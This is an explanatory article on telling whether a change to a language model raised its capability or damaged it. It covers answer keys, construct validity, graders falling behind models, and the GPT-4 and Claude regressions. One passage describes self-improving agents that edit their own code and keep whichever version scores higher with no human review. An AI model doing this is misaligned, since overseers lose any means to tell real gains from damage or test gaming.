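# Telling whether a change to an AI model raised its capability or damaged it, when nobody knows the right answers

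## Why a changed score does not show whether a model improved

Developers often change large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They train a model further on new data, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or replace it with a new version. To find out whether a change helped, they usually compare benchmark scores from before and after it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, the list of answers the test treats as correct. The key can differ from the ground truth, which is the answer that is in fact correct, whether or not anyone knows it. On a school arithmetic test, the two match on almost every question. The key may be wrong for a medical scan that specialists disagree about, and nobody can write a key for an open problem in mathematics.

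A model's capability is what it can reliably do across a stated range of tasks, rather than its score on one test. Damage is a change that lowers capability, even if the score rises. A developer can usually tell an improvement from damage with a trustworthy answer key and a broad enough test, but without a key, the same change in score could result from either.

### Thirty changed answers

Suppose that a developer puts 100 questions to a model, and that no person can answer any of them. The developer modifies the model and asks again. Seventy answers stay the same and 30 differ. If each question has exactly one correct answer, a changed answer went from wrong to right, from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. Call the numbers of these G (gained), L (lost) and W (still wrong). Then

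G + L + W = 30, and the net change in correct answers = G − L.

The developer cannot determine G, L or W from what they have observed, so the net change could be any whole number from −30 to +30. The count of 30 limits the size of the change but not its direction.

When the right answers are known, we can see that a change to a model can produce gains and losses at the same time. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied compressed versions of models that were current at the time, such as Llama 2. Across seven benchmarks, storing a model's internal numbers at lower precision moved its accuracy by 2% or less, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Gains and losses nearly balanced because compression overturned wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, and on a question with four options, roughly a third of the overturned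 wrong answers would land on the right option by luck. Wrong answers were easier to overturn because the chosen option usually had only a small lead over the next one. The models with many flips also did significantly worse than the originals in free-form conversation graded by GPT-4, a decline that their steady accuracy did not reflect.

Dutta and colleagues separate measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance, which show how much a model has changed from its earlier version. Compression aims to produce a faithful copy, so a large distance is a useful warning. When an update is meant to improve a model, a large distance could come from the improvement the developer hoped for or from serious damage.

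Ordinary updates show the same mixture. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares five pairs of older and newer models, all small ones with public weights, and calls a right answer that turns wrong a "negative flip". On HumanEval, a programming test, the older versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems analyzed, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu also tried to predict negative flips from the models' confidence and from the distance between the old and new outputs. Some distance measures remained informative even without data on which old answers had been correct, but none worked best across all tasks and updates, so a developer without an answer key would not know which one to use.

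### Three explanations of a higher score

If the developer has an answer key and the score rises from 60 to 70, the model may have become more capable, or it may have been damaged in a way that the test rewards. For example, if the key contains a mistake that people commonly make, a model that loses the knowledge needed to avoid that mistake will gain a point. The score may also have risen because the model's style changed, it recalled more questions from training, or it got better at a particular test format.

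A good deal of evidence supports this last explanation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists test questions leaking into training data and labelling errors by people as two familiar distortions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same score format or task structure, sometimes ranked models more alike than benchmarks on the same subject did. Style also matters when a model does the grading. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that AI reviewers of scientific papers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones.

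This ambiguity matters more when no person looks at the result. In the self-improving systems that Iacob and colleagues describe, an agent edits its own code, takes a test, and keeps the version with the higher score, whichever of the three explanations for the increase is correct.

A higher score on a single test of held-out questions, which the developer kept out of training, does not establish that a model's capability changed. Holding questions out deals with recall, but errors in the answer key or practice at the format can still affect the score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) is more confident, claiming that a higher held-out score establishes a change in capability, even if it does not establish that the training reward stayed faithful.

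### What a score is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when a score helps. In its odds form, for a higher score S and two rival explanations, more capability (C) and damage (D), it reads:

P(C | S) / P(D | S) = P(S | C) / P(S | D) × P(C) / P(D)

The last fraction is the prior odds, or how many times more probable the developer thought C was than D before the test. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the higher score is if C is true than if D is true. Their product is the odds after the test. When the likelihood ratio is 1, even an impressive score does not change the odds.

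Suppose a developer thinks a change to a model is equally likely to have raised its capability, damaged it, or only altered its style. A ten-point rise in score has probability 0.8 if capability rose, 0.2 if the model was damaged, and 0.8 if only the style changed, to one the grader prefers. Seeing that rise moves the odds from 1:1:1 to 4:1:4. The probability of damage falls from 33% to 11%, but the probability of more capability rises only to 44%, the same as that of a change in style. A thousand more questions of the same kind would shrink the random error but leave those two explanations equally probable. A test on which they predict different scores would help.

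The same holds for the 30 changed answers. Their number is evidence of damage only if damage tends to change more or fewer answers than improvement does, and someone has to learn whether it does from cases where the right answers are known.

### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they also score tests of attributes that nobody can observe directly. Test scores are easy to check when there is a criterion, which is an outcome independent of the test, such as a later diagnosis or a won game. An investigator gives the test, records the criterion for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. Attributes such as anxiety or intelligence may have no adequate criterion. For these, a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 introduced the term "construct validity",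 meaning the degree to which a test measures the attribute, or "construct", that it is said to measure.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of this idea. In its example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no further justification if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should give a different result. The investigator then collects evidence for which the explanations predict different results: ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, scores on another anxiety scale, and correlations with career aims, which should be high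 if ambition is the true explanation and negligible if it is not. In terms of Bayes' rule, the investigator is looking for findings with likelihood ratios far from 1.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of validity to AI, treating it as a property of the claim someone draws from a score. The paper uses "criterion" broadly, for anything directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, and "construct" for something abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs much more evidence than the claim that it will also solve textbook linear algebra problems. To support the claim about reasoning, the score should agree with other measures of reasoning (convergent validity) and should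 not simply follow measures of something else, such as memorisation (discriminant validity).

Many benchmarks come without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity and 16.0% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested for discriminant validity and found that the rankings of models from benchmarks labelled with different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed as strongly as those from benchmarks that shared a label. A single general ability behind all the tests would also produce this pattern, so the correlations alone do not prove the benchmarks faulty. But they do make a rise on a "reasoning" benchmark weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

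### When the graders fall behind

In the cases so far, the people who wrote the answer key knew more than the model. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that grading by human judgement stops working once a system passes the best humans, and can then give better systems lower scores. While experts know more than the system, moving closer to their answers usually means it has improved. Once it detects things that experts miss, it loses points each time it correctly disagrees with them.

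His example is a cancer that no human can find on a scan. Suppose a set of scans contains 60 cancers, and experts have marked 50 of them. If those marks are used as the answer key, a model that flags exactly those 50 gets a perfect score. If the model then improves and flags all 60, the ten that the experts missed are counted as false alarms, and its score falls.

Manheim allows for exceptions, such as chess engines, which can be judged by their wins against one another instead of by grandmasters' opinions. Some of the ten patients would have a diagnosis a year later, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back to check. Treatment is harder to check because doctors would reject a drug that looked wrong to them, so the patient would never take it and no outcome would show that the model had been right.

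A damaged model that finds the 50 marked cancers and raises ten false alarms gets the same score as a model that finds those 50 and ten real cancers nobody had marked. A falling score is therefore not evidence of superhuman skill. To judge which model they have, developers can rely only on how likely each was before the test.

People have, however, come to trust some measurements over the human judgement that first supported them. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first accepted the thermometer because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Observers then proved to agree closely on its readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and physics eventually explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Their other example, the intelligence test, is less secure. People first trusted these tests because the results agreed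 with schoolteachers' judgements, yet by 1955 Cronbach and Meehl would trust an IQ score of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. People trusted the thermometer because of regularities that anyone could check. A test of AI systems beyond human level would need similar support, and known answers provide only part of it. Iacob and colleagues let their automated graders evolve but adopt a new one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. They concede that this fixed set prevents drift but also limits the evaluation to what those examples can measure.

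### The post-comprehension regime

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, define a "post-comprehension regime" as the situation in which current ways of benchmarking cannot measure any significant improvement in the leading models. In it, one or more of four conditions hold:

- **A1.** Humans cannot reliably produce questions at the frontier of what models can do.
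- **A2.** Ground truths are unavailable: a model may propose a reference answer, but humans cannot verify it.
- **A3.** Humans cannot evaluate an answer as a whole.
- **A4.** Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because humans cannot tell a real challenge from an ambiguous or ill-posed question.

A2 alone is enough to produce the puzzle of the 30 changed answers. A correct answer still exists, but there is no answer key that anyone has reason to trust.

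For A1, Marro and colleagues point to the work needed to write hard problems. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, reportedly took research mathematicians months of work for a few hundred problems, and making problems longer to make them harder often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty. A4 follows from the fact that one must nearly solve a problem to know whether it looks hard because it calls for a new idea, because its author left something out, or because it has no solution.

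A natural objection to A2 and A3 is that software can check what people cannot, as proof assistants such as Lean do when they verify formal proofs. Marro and colleagues answer that many tasks are hard to translate into formal language, and that the formal statement may not match the question someone meant to ask. They add that when a machine-written proof is too long for people to inspect, they have to trust the AI that wrote it. This last point seems overstated, since Lean checks every proof by the same rules, whatever its length and whoever wrote it, though people must still make sure that the theorem is the right one. Outside mathematics and programming, the first two answers are the main reasons that software cannot settle the matter.

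### Rehearsing on questions with known answers

When no answer key exists, developers can use oracle-free evaluation, in which a model or procedure called a validator judges candidate answers without one. Researchers check whether a validator is reliable by running a surrogate test. They have it judge candidate answers to hard questions whose correct answers are known but hidden from it, then compare its verdicts with the key.

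*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 questions that nobody had answered on the Stack Exchange websites, so it had to test its validators on other questions with known answers. It first used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts. It then applied the same validators, without adjustment, to 30 answered questions selected by the same criteria as the unsolved ones, and the pattern of accuracy was similar. Only 40% of the answers that the most precise validator approved were correct. Six validators of varying strength ranked five models in different orders, and the strongest validator's ranking matched the true order. A developer comparing an old and a new version of a model needs to know which is better, but unsolved questions have no answer key to show which validator's ranking is right.

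*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had language models judge 4,530 answers, with ground truth drawn from 45,441 experimental records on perovskite solar cells. When the reference answers were withheld, the best judges' agreement with the truth fell to 0.557, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smaller judges that ran locally gave the top ranks to models that had answered without sources and made things up. A developer who relied on those judges could have mistaken a damaged model for an improved one.

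A surrogate test, which tries a validator on questions with known answers, can expose a bad validator. Confirming that a validator is good is much harder, because the developer must assume that the result also holds for questions without known answers. The validator may do well on the test questions because they are ones that somebody managed to answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) offers some evidence for this concern. It split queries by whether a large model could repair a faulty response unaided, then had that model judge pairs of a smaller model's responses, where one was known to have fixed the fault and the other to have failed. The large model judged less accurately on the queries where its own repairs had failed. If validators behave the same way, their accuracy on the surrogate test will overstate their accuracy on the unsolved questions.

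Marro and colleagues simulate a future in which AI has outmatched humans through their choice of judge rather than their choice of questions. Weak models such as GPT-3.5 take the place of the humans and rule on disputed claims about the answers of much stronger models. The weak models' rulings largely agreed with those of human experts. But the experts could skip questions outside their competence, so the agreement covers only disputes that a qualified person could settle.

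## Two model changes that tests misread: GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in 2025

Researchers can know every right answer on a test and still misjudge whether a model got better or worse. Over three months in 2023, the main change in how GPT-4 handled prime numbers was its default answer, but a test seemed to show that it had lost nearly all its skill at recognising them. In 2025 Claude's answers did get worse for several weeks, and the tests run by its maker, Anthropic, did not detect the decline.

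### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

OpenAI gave developers access to two versions of GPT-4, dated March and June 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both versions the same questions. One test in the first version of their paper had 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

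In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". They ran the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the models did the arithmetic. When asked about 19997, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes it would need to try, then said that none of them divided the number, without trying any.

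The table shows how three simple ways of answering would score on numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 if the composites were a random sample from that range.

| How the model answers | Primes | Composites | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

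If a developer replaces a model that always says "prime" with one that always says "composite", the score falls by 100 points on primes and rises by 100 on composites. On the balanced set, the score stays at 50%, which is correct because neither model can tell primes from composites.

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper and extended the test to 1,000 numbers, including composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is close to what a model would get on a balanced set by calling every number composite. A model could reach the March score without real skill by checking only the last digit, as the last row of the table shows. The March version used this shortcut on 16450. On 4323, where the last digit does not help, it wrongly stated that 3 leaves a remainder. The match between the shortcut's score and GPT-4's 84% may still be a coincidence. Narayanan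 and Kapoor had excluded composites with any factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts, which probably explains why they found all the models equally bad.

The June version also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply on the original 500 primes shrank from 821 characters to 4. The revised paper shows the effect on a second task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's newer version looked much worse when the prompt included the instruction, with accuracy falling from 83.6% to 35.2%, but slightly better when it didn't, with accuracy rising from 27.0% to 32.0%.

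Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, while later and cheaper fine-tuning mostly changes which of them it displays. They saw no evidence in the first version of the paper that GPT-4 had lost any capability. In a talk that October, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out. Their argument is convincing for the primes. The happy-number results are harder to dismiss, because a model cannot get 83.6% of those counts right with a default answer. A prompt that made the June version work through the steps and recover the March score would have settled the matter in their favour.

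### Correct code that failed the test

The programming results reversed when Chen and colleagues changed the scoring. They asked GPT-4 to solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against its own tests, and to reply with code only. The share of replies that LeetCode accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the submissions invalid. When the researchers removed everything except the code, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%.

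Which pair of numbers to use depends on the claim. A company whose software feeds GPT-4's replies straight into another program had a real problem in June. But the second pair is a better measure of GPT-4's programming ability, and it suggests that this had improved.

Formatting can also make the newer version look better than it is. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The March version scored 1.2% and the newer version scored 37.8%. In the example they give, the March version had found the right answer but had not written it in the format the program required, so the program returned an error.

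### Three faults in the servers that ran Claude

In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while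 others noticed nothing.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From August 25, the servers occasionally gave a high probability to text that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply or obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine.

The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. A bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results, but only for certain configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected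 Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company did not say what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations missed the three faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not make the final answer wrong. The company did not run its quality tests continuously on the live systems, where the routing fault occurred. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

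Averaging would also have made the routing fault hard to see. Suppose a misrouted request was ten percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy would fall by 0.08 points, and even at the peak, when 16% were misrouted, by only 1.6 points.

Anthropic reversed the faulty changes, added a check for unexpected characters, and replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

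### Claude Code in 2026

Users made similar complaints the next spring. Fortune (2026) reported that users were cancelling subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributed the decline to three changes to the product around the model.

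On March 4 the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten waiting times. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality. It accepted that loss in exchange for shorter waits, and later called this the wrong trade-off. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 the company added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more.

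That last change had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to these instructions, and it gradually releases changes that might reduce quality.

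In both years, users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it. But complaints alone are weak evidence, and Anthropic said it could not at first tell them from the normal variation in feedback. Many people were sure in 2023 that GPT-4 had become worse, and one explanation Narayanan and Kapoor discuss is that people notice more of a model's limitations the more they use it.

### Testing the same questions before and after

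A developer can avoid the mistake made with the primes by making each possible answer correct equally often and by choosing items that have no easy shortcut. The prompt, the settings and the program that extracts the answers should be the same for both versions. Even then, a prompt may suit one version better, as happened with the happy numbers, so it is useful to repeat the test with a second prompt.

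The developer should also run each version more than once, because a model's answers vary even when nobody has changed it. Models usually choose tokens partly at random. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that even without this randomness, the same model can give different answers on different hardware, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Chen and colleagues measured this variation in an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, but when they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers differed, so most of the change was not random variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a "null test", which compares a model with itself, as a standard part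 of its method.

The next step is to compare the two versions question by question. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 points between March and June, while 12.2% of its answers changed. At least 4.5% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong, and up to 3.9% could have gone from wrong to right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from these differences on individual questions, because both versions tend to find the same questions hard. With G answers gained and L lost out of N, the change in accuracy and its standard error are:

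d = (G − L) / N

SE = √[ ((G + L)/N − d²) / N ]

Suppose a model gets 350 of 500 questions right before an update and 334 after it, a fall of 3.2 percentage points. If the developer treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 2.6, so the update might have helped. Now suppose the developer compares the two answers to each question and finds that 33 went from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right. The standard error is then 1.4 points, and the interval runs from a fall of 6.0 points to a fall of 0.4.

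Kübler and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea, based on a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. They ignore the questions that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the update did not change accuracy overall, each of the other 50 questions is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss, and the probability of 33 or more losses is about 1.6%. They applied the test to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, and found that a fall of only 0.79 points was very unlikely to be chance. They also object to Dutta and colleagues' proposal to treat flips alone as a sign of damage, because answers flip even when nobody has modified the model.

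Small tests still miss small declines. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) calculates that a test of 500 questions, 10% of which flip between right and wrong, has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 4.0 points. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall of 1.6 points, as in the example of misrouted Claude requests, would take about 3,000 questions.

Standard errors can be too small as well as too large. If a developer asks each question ten times and counts the results as ten separate questions, the test seems more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one usually reported. The developer can correct this by treating all the answers to one question as a group.

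All these calculations need an answer key, and they account only for random error. On the 500 primes, GPT-4 dropped from 488 right answers to 12, so at least 476 answers changed from right to wrong. A paired test would have shown that the decline was overwhelmingly statistically significant, but not that GPT-4 had switched its default answer.

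## Answer keys that contain errors

The paired test scores answers against the key even where the key is wrong, so it cannot detect when an improved model scored lower because of those errors.

### How a better model can score lower

Suppose that a share e of the questions on a test are miskeyed, meaning that the answer in the key is wrong. Let a be a model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions, and let m be how often it gives the wrong keyed answer on the miskeyed ones. Then:

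score = (1 − e)a + em

The second term consists entirely of points for mistakes. To get the model's true accuracy, replace m with t, which is how often it answers the miskeyed questions correctly:

true accuracy = (1 − e)a + et

For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 100 of them miskeyed, so that *e* = 0.10. A developer updates a model, and *a* rises from 0.90 to 0.93. The old version often makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, so *m* is 0.60 and *t* is 0.30. The new version makes those mistakes much less often, so *m* falls to 0.20 and *t* rises to 0.75.

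| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 900 correctly keyed questions | 810 | 837 |
| Points for repeating mistakes in the key | 60 | 20 |
| **Score** | **87.0%** | **85.7%** |
| Right answers to the 100 miskeyed questions | 30 | 75 |
| **True accuracy** | **84.0%** | **91.2%** |

The new version gets 72 more questions right, but 13 fewer of its answers match the key. If the update had gone the other way, from the second column to the first, the developer would have seen the score rise from 85.7% to 87.0% even though the model got 72 fewer questions right.

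The score changes by (1 − e)Δa + eΔm, where Δ denotes a change. When a rises, the score still falls if m drops by more than (1 − e)/e times that rise. With 10% of questions miskeyed, that multiple is nine, so m must fall by more than 27 points to outweigh a three-point rise in a. In the example, m fell by 40. With only 3% miskeyed, the multiple is about 32, and m would have to fall by 97 points to cancel the same rise. A small share of errors can therefore lower the score when the improvement is small, but will rarely do so when it is large.

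A perfect model has a = 1 and m = 0, so its score is 1 − e, or 90% here. Any model that scores higher has repeated some of the key's mistakes. A model that scored 95% would have given the key's wrong answer to at least half of the miskeyed questions. It may have seen the key during training, or learned from the same mistaken sources as the people who wrote it.

### Label errors in ten well-known test sets

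Before chatbots, in many standard machine learning tests, a model classified images, texts or sounds, and the answer key was a list of labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten of these test sets for mistakes. They used a classifier to assign a probability to every possible label for each example, then used these probabilities to estimate how many examples had the wrong label. They flagged that many, starting with those where another label's probability exceeded the given label's by the most. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest test sets. If fewer than three of the five agreed with the given label, the researchers counted it as an error.

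On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. It was about 6% for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories that was then the main test of image recognition. These rates are too low because the workers saw only examples that a classifier had flagged. Experts who examined some unflagged ImageNet images rejected 16% of the labels, which suggested that the true rate for ImageNet was closer to 20%. More than half of the rejected images fitted both the given label and another one, so a more lenient judge would find far fewer errors.

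Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image classifiers. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking on the whole test. They also ranked the classifiers on only the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. There, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The researchers suggested that larger models were better at learning the systematic mistakes in ImageNet's labels, which appear in both its training and test data. In the formula, the models that scored best on the original labels of these images had the highest m.

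To see when this would matter, they removed correctly labelled images from the test so that the 1,428 mislabelled ones made up a larger share of it, and scored the models on the corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

The way the researchers chose these images may explain part of the reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to flag errors in ImageNet, and included an image in the subset only if the workers preferred the label the ResNet-50 had proposed. This gave ResNet-50 an advantage on the corrected labels, where it rose to second place. ResNet-18 has the same basic design, so it may have benefited from that similarity as well as from its small size.

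### When the errors cancel out

In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) defend a test whose answer key they know is imperfect. One task is to work out how a program's running time or memory use grows with the size of its input. The researchers produced the key with software that runs each program and measures the growth. In a check on samples of 125 programs, the software's labels matched those of human annotators in 84% of cases for running time and 82% for memory.

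Chambon and colleagues argue that a gap of a few points between two models can still be meaningful despite an error rate of 16%, because every model is scored against the same wrong labels. These errors lower all the scores together and largely cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. They tested this by deliberately changing about 15% of the labels. On running time, every model lost between 11% and 14% of its score, and at most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. Giving each model its own separate set of wrong labels would have made the random variation in the gap between two models two to three times as large.

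The cancellation failed in one case. When the researchers replaced labels for memory use with the next more efficient category, 9 of 66 pairs of models swapped places. Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5% while every other model's fell. Before the change, 60% of its wrong answers had been exactly one category too efficient, a larger share than for any other model, so the new labels often matched them.

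The results in both papers fit the formula. If two models have the same m, the difference between their scores is (1 − e) times the difference in a, so errors in the key shrink the gap but leave the better model ahead. The ranking can change only if one model repeats the key's mistakes more often than the other. Chambon and colleagues point out that none of their models had trained on the software's labels, whereas the image classifiers had trained on labels with the same kinds of error as the test.

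If the answer is a number or formula and the key contains a random slip, neither version of the model is likely to make the same slip, so m is close to zero for both. Errors are more likely to mislead a developer comparing the two versions when the wrong answer is a popular misconception, when there are only a few options, or when the update used training data from the people who wrote the test. An update meant to remove a misconception is the worst case, because it lowers m by design.

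### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

When models do too well on a test, its makers often build a harder one from the questions that models still get wrong. Some of those questions may be ones where the model's answer is right and the key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, where two separate projects have had people recheck all 50,000 validation images. According to the more recent project, ReImageNet, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers and kept the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong according to the original labels. Of the images in this set that ReImageNet's annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong original label.

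The share of wrong labels among the images that pass the filter is πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels at the start, c is the share of mislabelled images that pass, and f is the share of all images that pass. Guo's figures imply that about 21% of the mislabelled images passed, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A strict filter for difficulty therefore favours mislabelled images, which then stay in the test.

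ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark, came from such a filter, which kept images that a model called CLIP failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed views. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo found that for 32% of these, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct.

Correcting these answers can change a model's accuracy a lot or very little, depending on the method. Guo first accepted the original label as well as any category that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. He then accepted only the categories that were in the image, and left out images that contained none of ImageNet's categories. On the remaining images, the model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. Of the answers that had been marked wrong, 26% were now marked right, but 13% of those that had been marked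 right were now marked wrong, because the model had given the same wrong answers as the key.

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives e(t − m), the true accuracy minus the score. Correcting the key therefore changes a model's score very little if the model was right on the miskeyed questions about as often as it repeated the key's mistakes. The methods differ so much because the lenient one adds the points for t without subtracting the points for m.

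The rankings changed much less than the lenient scores did. Under the strict method, the correlation between the old and new rankings of 103 models was 0.93, where 1 means identical, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. This supports Chambon and colleagues' argument, even though about a third of the key was wrong. It is less reassuring for a developer whose old and new versions are only a point apart, since such pairs are the most likely to swap places.

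People can prevent much of the build-up by checking what the filter lets through. For ImageNet-A, another benchmark of difficult photographs, annotators selected clear images of a single object after the filter had run. In Guo's sample of 200 ImageNet-A images, one annotator judged 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. But the annotator could not decide on 60 of the images, so the true rate is uncertain.

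### Errors in the hardest tests of language models

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, selected partly because the leading models of the time failed them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse combined AI analysis with human review and, based on published research, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading. It noticed the errors while testing its own agents on these questions, so the search probably began because a model disagreed with the key. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

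This may be partly because of how the test's makers checked the questions. According to The Decoder, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to verify the answer fully. Favouring questions that models fail, then reviewing them quickly, is likely to let through many wrong answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam. Outside experts first reviewed each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several leading models also tried the question eight times each, and the researchers compared their answers with the key to find extreme disagreements. Another group of experts then approved 668 questions as they stood. For questions with repairable flaws, two teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and experts chose the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still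 uncertain. Some of the revised questions had flaws only in the wording or the worked solution, so the number of wrong keys is smaller than 1,143.

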